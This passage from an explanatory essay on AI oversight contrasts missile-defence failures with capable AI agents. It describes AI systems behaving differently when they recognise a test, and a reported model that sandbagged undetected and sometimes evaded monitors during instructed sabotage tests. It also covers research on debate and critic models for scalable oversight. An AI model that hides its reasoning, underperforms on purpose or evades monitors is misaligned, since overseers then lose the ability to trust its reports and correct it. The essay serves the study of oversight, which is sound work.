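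### A missile battery does not model its operator

These lessons all come from machines much simpler than a capable AI system. The Patriot computer misled its crew, but it did not model their beliefs and could not adjust its display to win their approval. An AI system trained on human conversations and ratings may become good at predicting what its overseer will accept. The student's chatbot is a simple example. Better crew training and a clearer screen might have saved the Tornado, but such measures would be less effective against software that adapts to them.

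AI agents are also harder to test than missiles because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, which a missile cannot do. Apollo Research lists *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the limits of outside testing, and says its work with OpenAI showed that this awareness affects behaviour. A company that tests an operator and an AI agent together might therefore measure the operator accurately but overestimate the agent. Records from ordinary use can help because the agent has fewer signs that it is being evaluated.

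Researchers can also read a model's *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working through a problem. This text can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, and a missile battery produces nothing like it. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In safety documentation quoted by Gizmodo, the company called the decrease in how well it could be monitored "substantial". Astra was better at controlling what appeared in its chain of thought and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

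OpenAI stressed that these results come largely from tests in which people instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text. Its other tests suggested that Astra respects safety limits better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The improvement may well be real, but the flags are weaker evidence of it than they would be if the model were easier to monitor. A model can receive fewer flags because it behaves better or because it hides more. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit alignment that do not depend on the chain of thought.

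Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers of the network repeatedly, and other companies might take this approach further. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because later models built this way might reason without leaving anything a person could read. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable. Such a standard would be a form of control at the design stage, and it would need a measurable minimum to avoid becoming as vague as "meaningful" human control.

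### When the overseer understands less than the system

A weapons operator does not need to understand every circuit in the weapon. Kakko, borrowing a comparison from an earlier paper by Holland Michel, notes that most people could not explain how a toaster works but have a good mental model of how it turns bread into toast. An officer can have a similar model of an interceptor. An equivalent is harder to identify for an AI system that writes a proof or a large program its overseer cannot follow, because she may be unable to recognise a wrong result even with plenty of time.

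*Scalable oversight* is research on using AI to help people judge work they cannot check alone. Kakko suggested something similar for weapons in 2022, with a simple AI system explaining the decisions of a more complex one. Kakko also asked who would check the explainer. Carey and Everitt mention a version in which AI advisers debate the merits of a plan, as one way to help a user be vigilant.

In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models debated a question about a story that the human judges could not read. One model always argued for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and software checked whether their quotations from the story were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate.

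However, the judges could have understood the story if they had been given it. They were more like the Patriot crew, who were missing one radio reply, than like a person reviewing a proof beyond her training. Genuine quotations can also mislead, as cited passages did in the dermatology study.

In another 2024 study, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more of the bugs that people had inserted than paid human reviewers did, but it sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with the model found about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports. These reviewers made a measurable contribution, unlike many of the human reviewers in medicine and bail.

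Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be better at criticising answers and at defending wrong ones. The method also has a limit that does not depend on the model. Khan and colleagues could score their judges because they already knew the answers, and McAleese and colleagues could count the inserted bugs because they knew where the bugs were. Nobody has that knowledge for work that no person can check, so an overseer would have to assume that a method which helped people find known mistakes also works on mistakes that no human would recognise.
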